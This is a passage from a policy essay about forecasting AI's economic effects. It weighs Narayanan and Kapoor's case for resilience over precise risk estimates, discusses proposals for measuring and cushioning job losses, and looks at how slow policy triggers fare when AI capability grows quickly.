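Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to AI. In a 2024 essay they argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no suitably comparable past events and no tested theory to base them on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, and that governments should build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor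 favour measures that help whether or not AI progress is fast, such as stronger cyber defences, and oppose drastic restrictions that would do damage if the fears behind them proved wrong.

Their argument against precise long-range probabilities is strong, given how few independent tests AI forecasters have faced. But their expectation of slow adoption is also a forecast. Evidence from 2026 on firms' use of AI supports it so far, but AI capability has advanced much faster than most experts expected. If adoption also sped up, governments that had counted on decades to adapt would be badly prepared.

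Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about job losses does not justify failing to help workers now. At the Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said that systems for measuring AI's effects should be "resilient across several possible futures" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). She suggested linking business surveys to hiring and wage records, which would help with both forecasting and resilience.

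Resilience still costs money, and a government can't prepare equally well for everything. A policy designed to expand when job losses pass a set level works only if the government can expand it in time. If a retraining programme takes 18 months to expand and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will grow more than twentyfold before the programme is ready. To set the trigger early enough, officials need a forecast that looks at least 18 months ahead.
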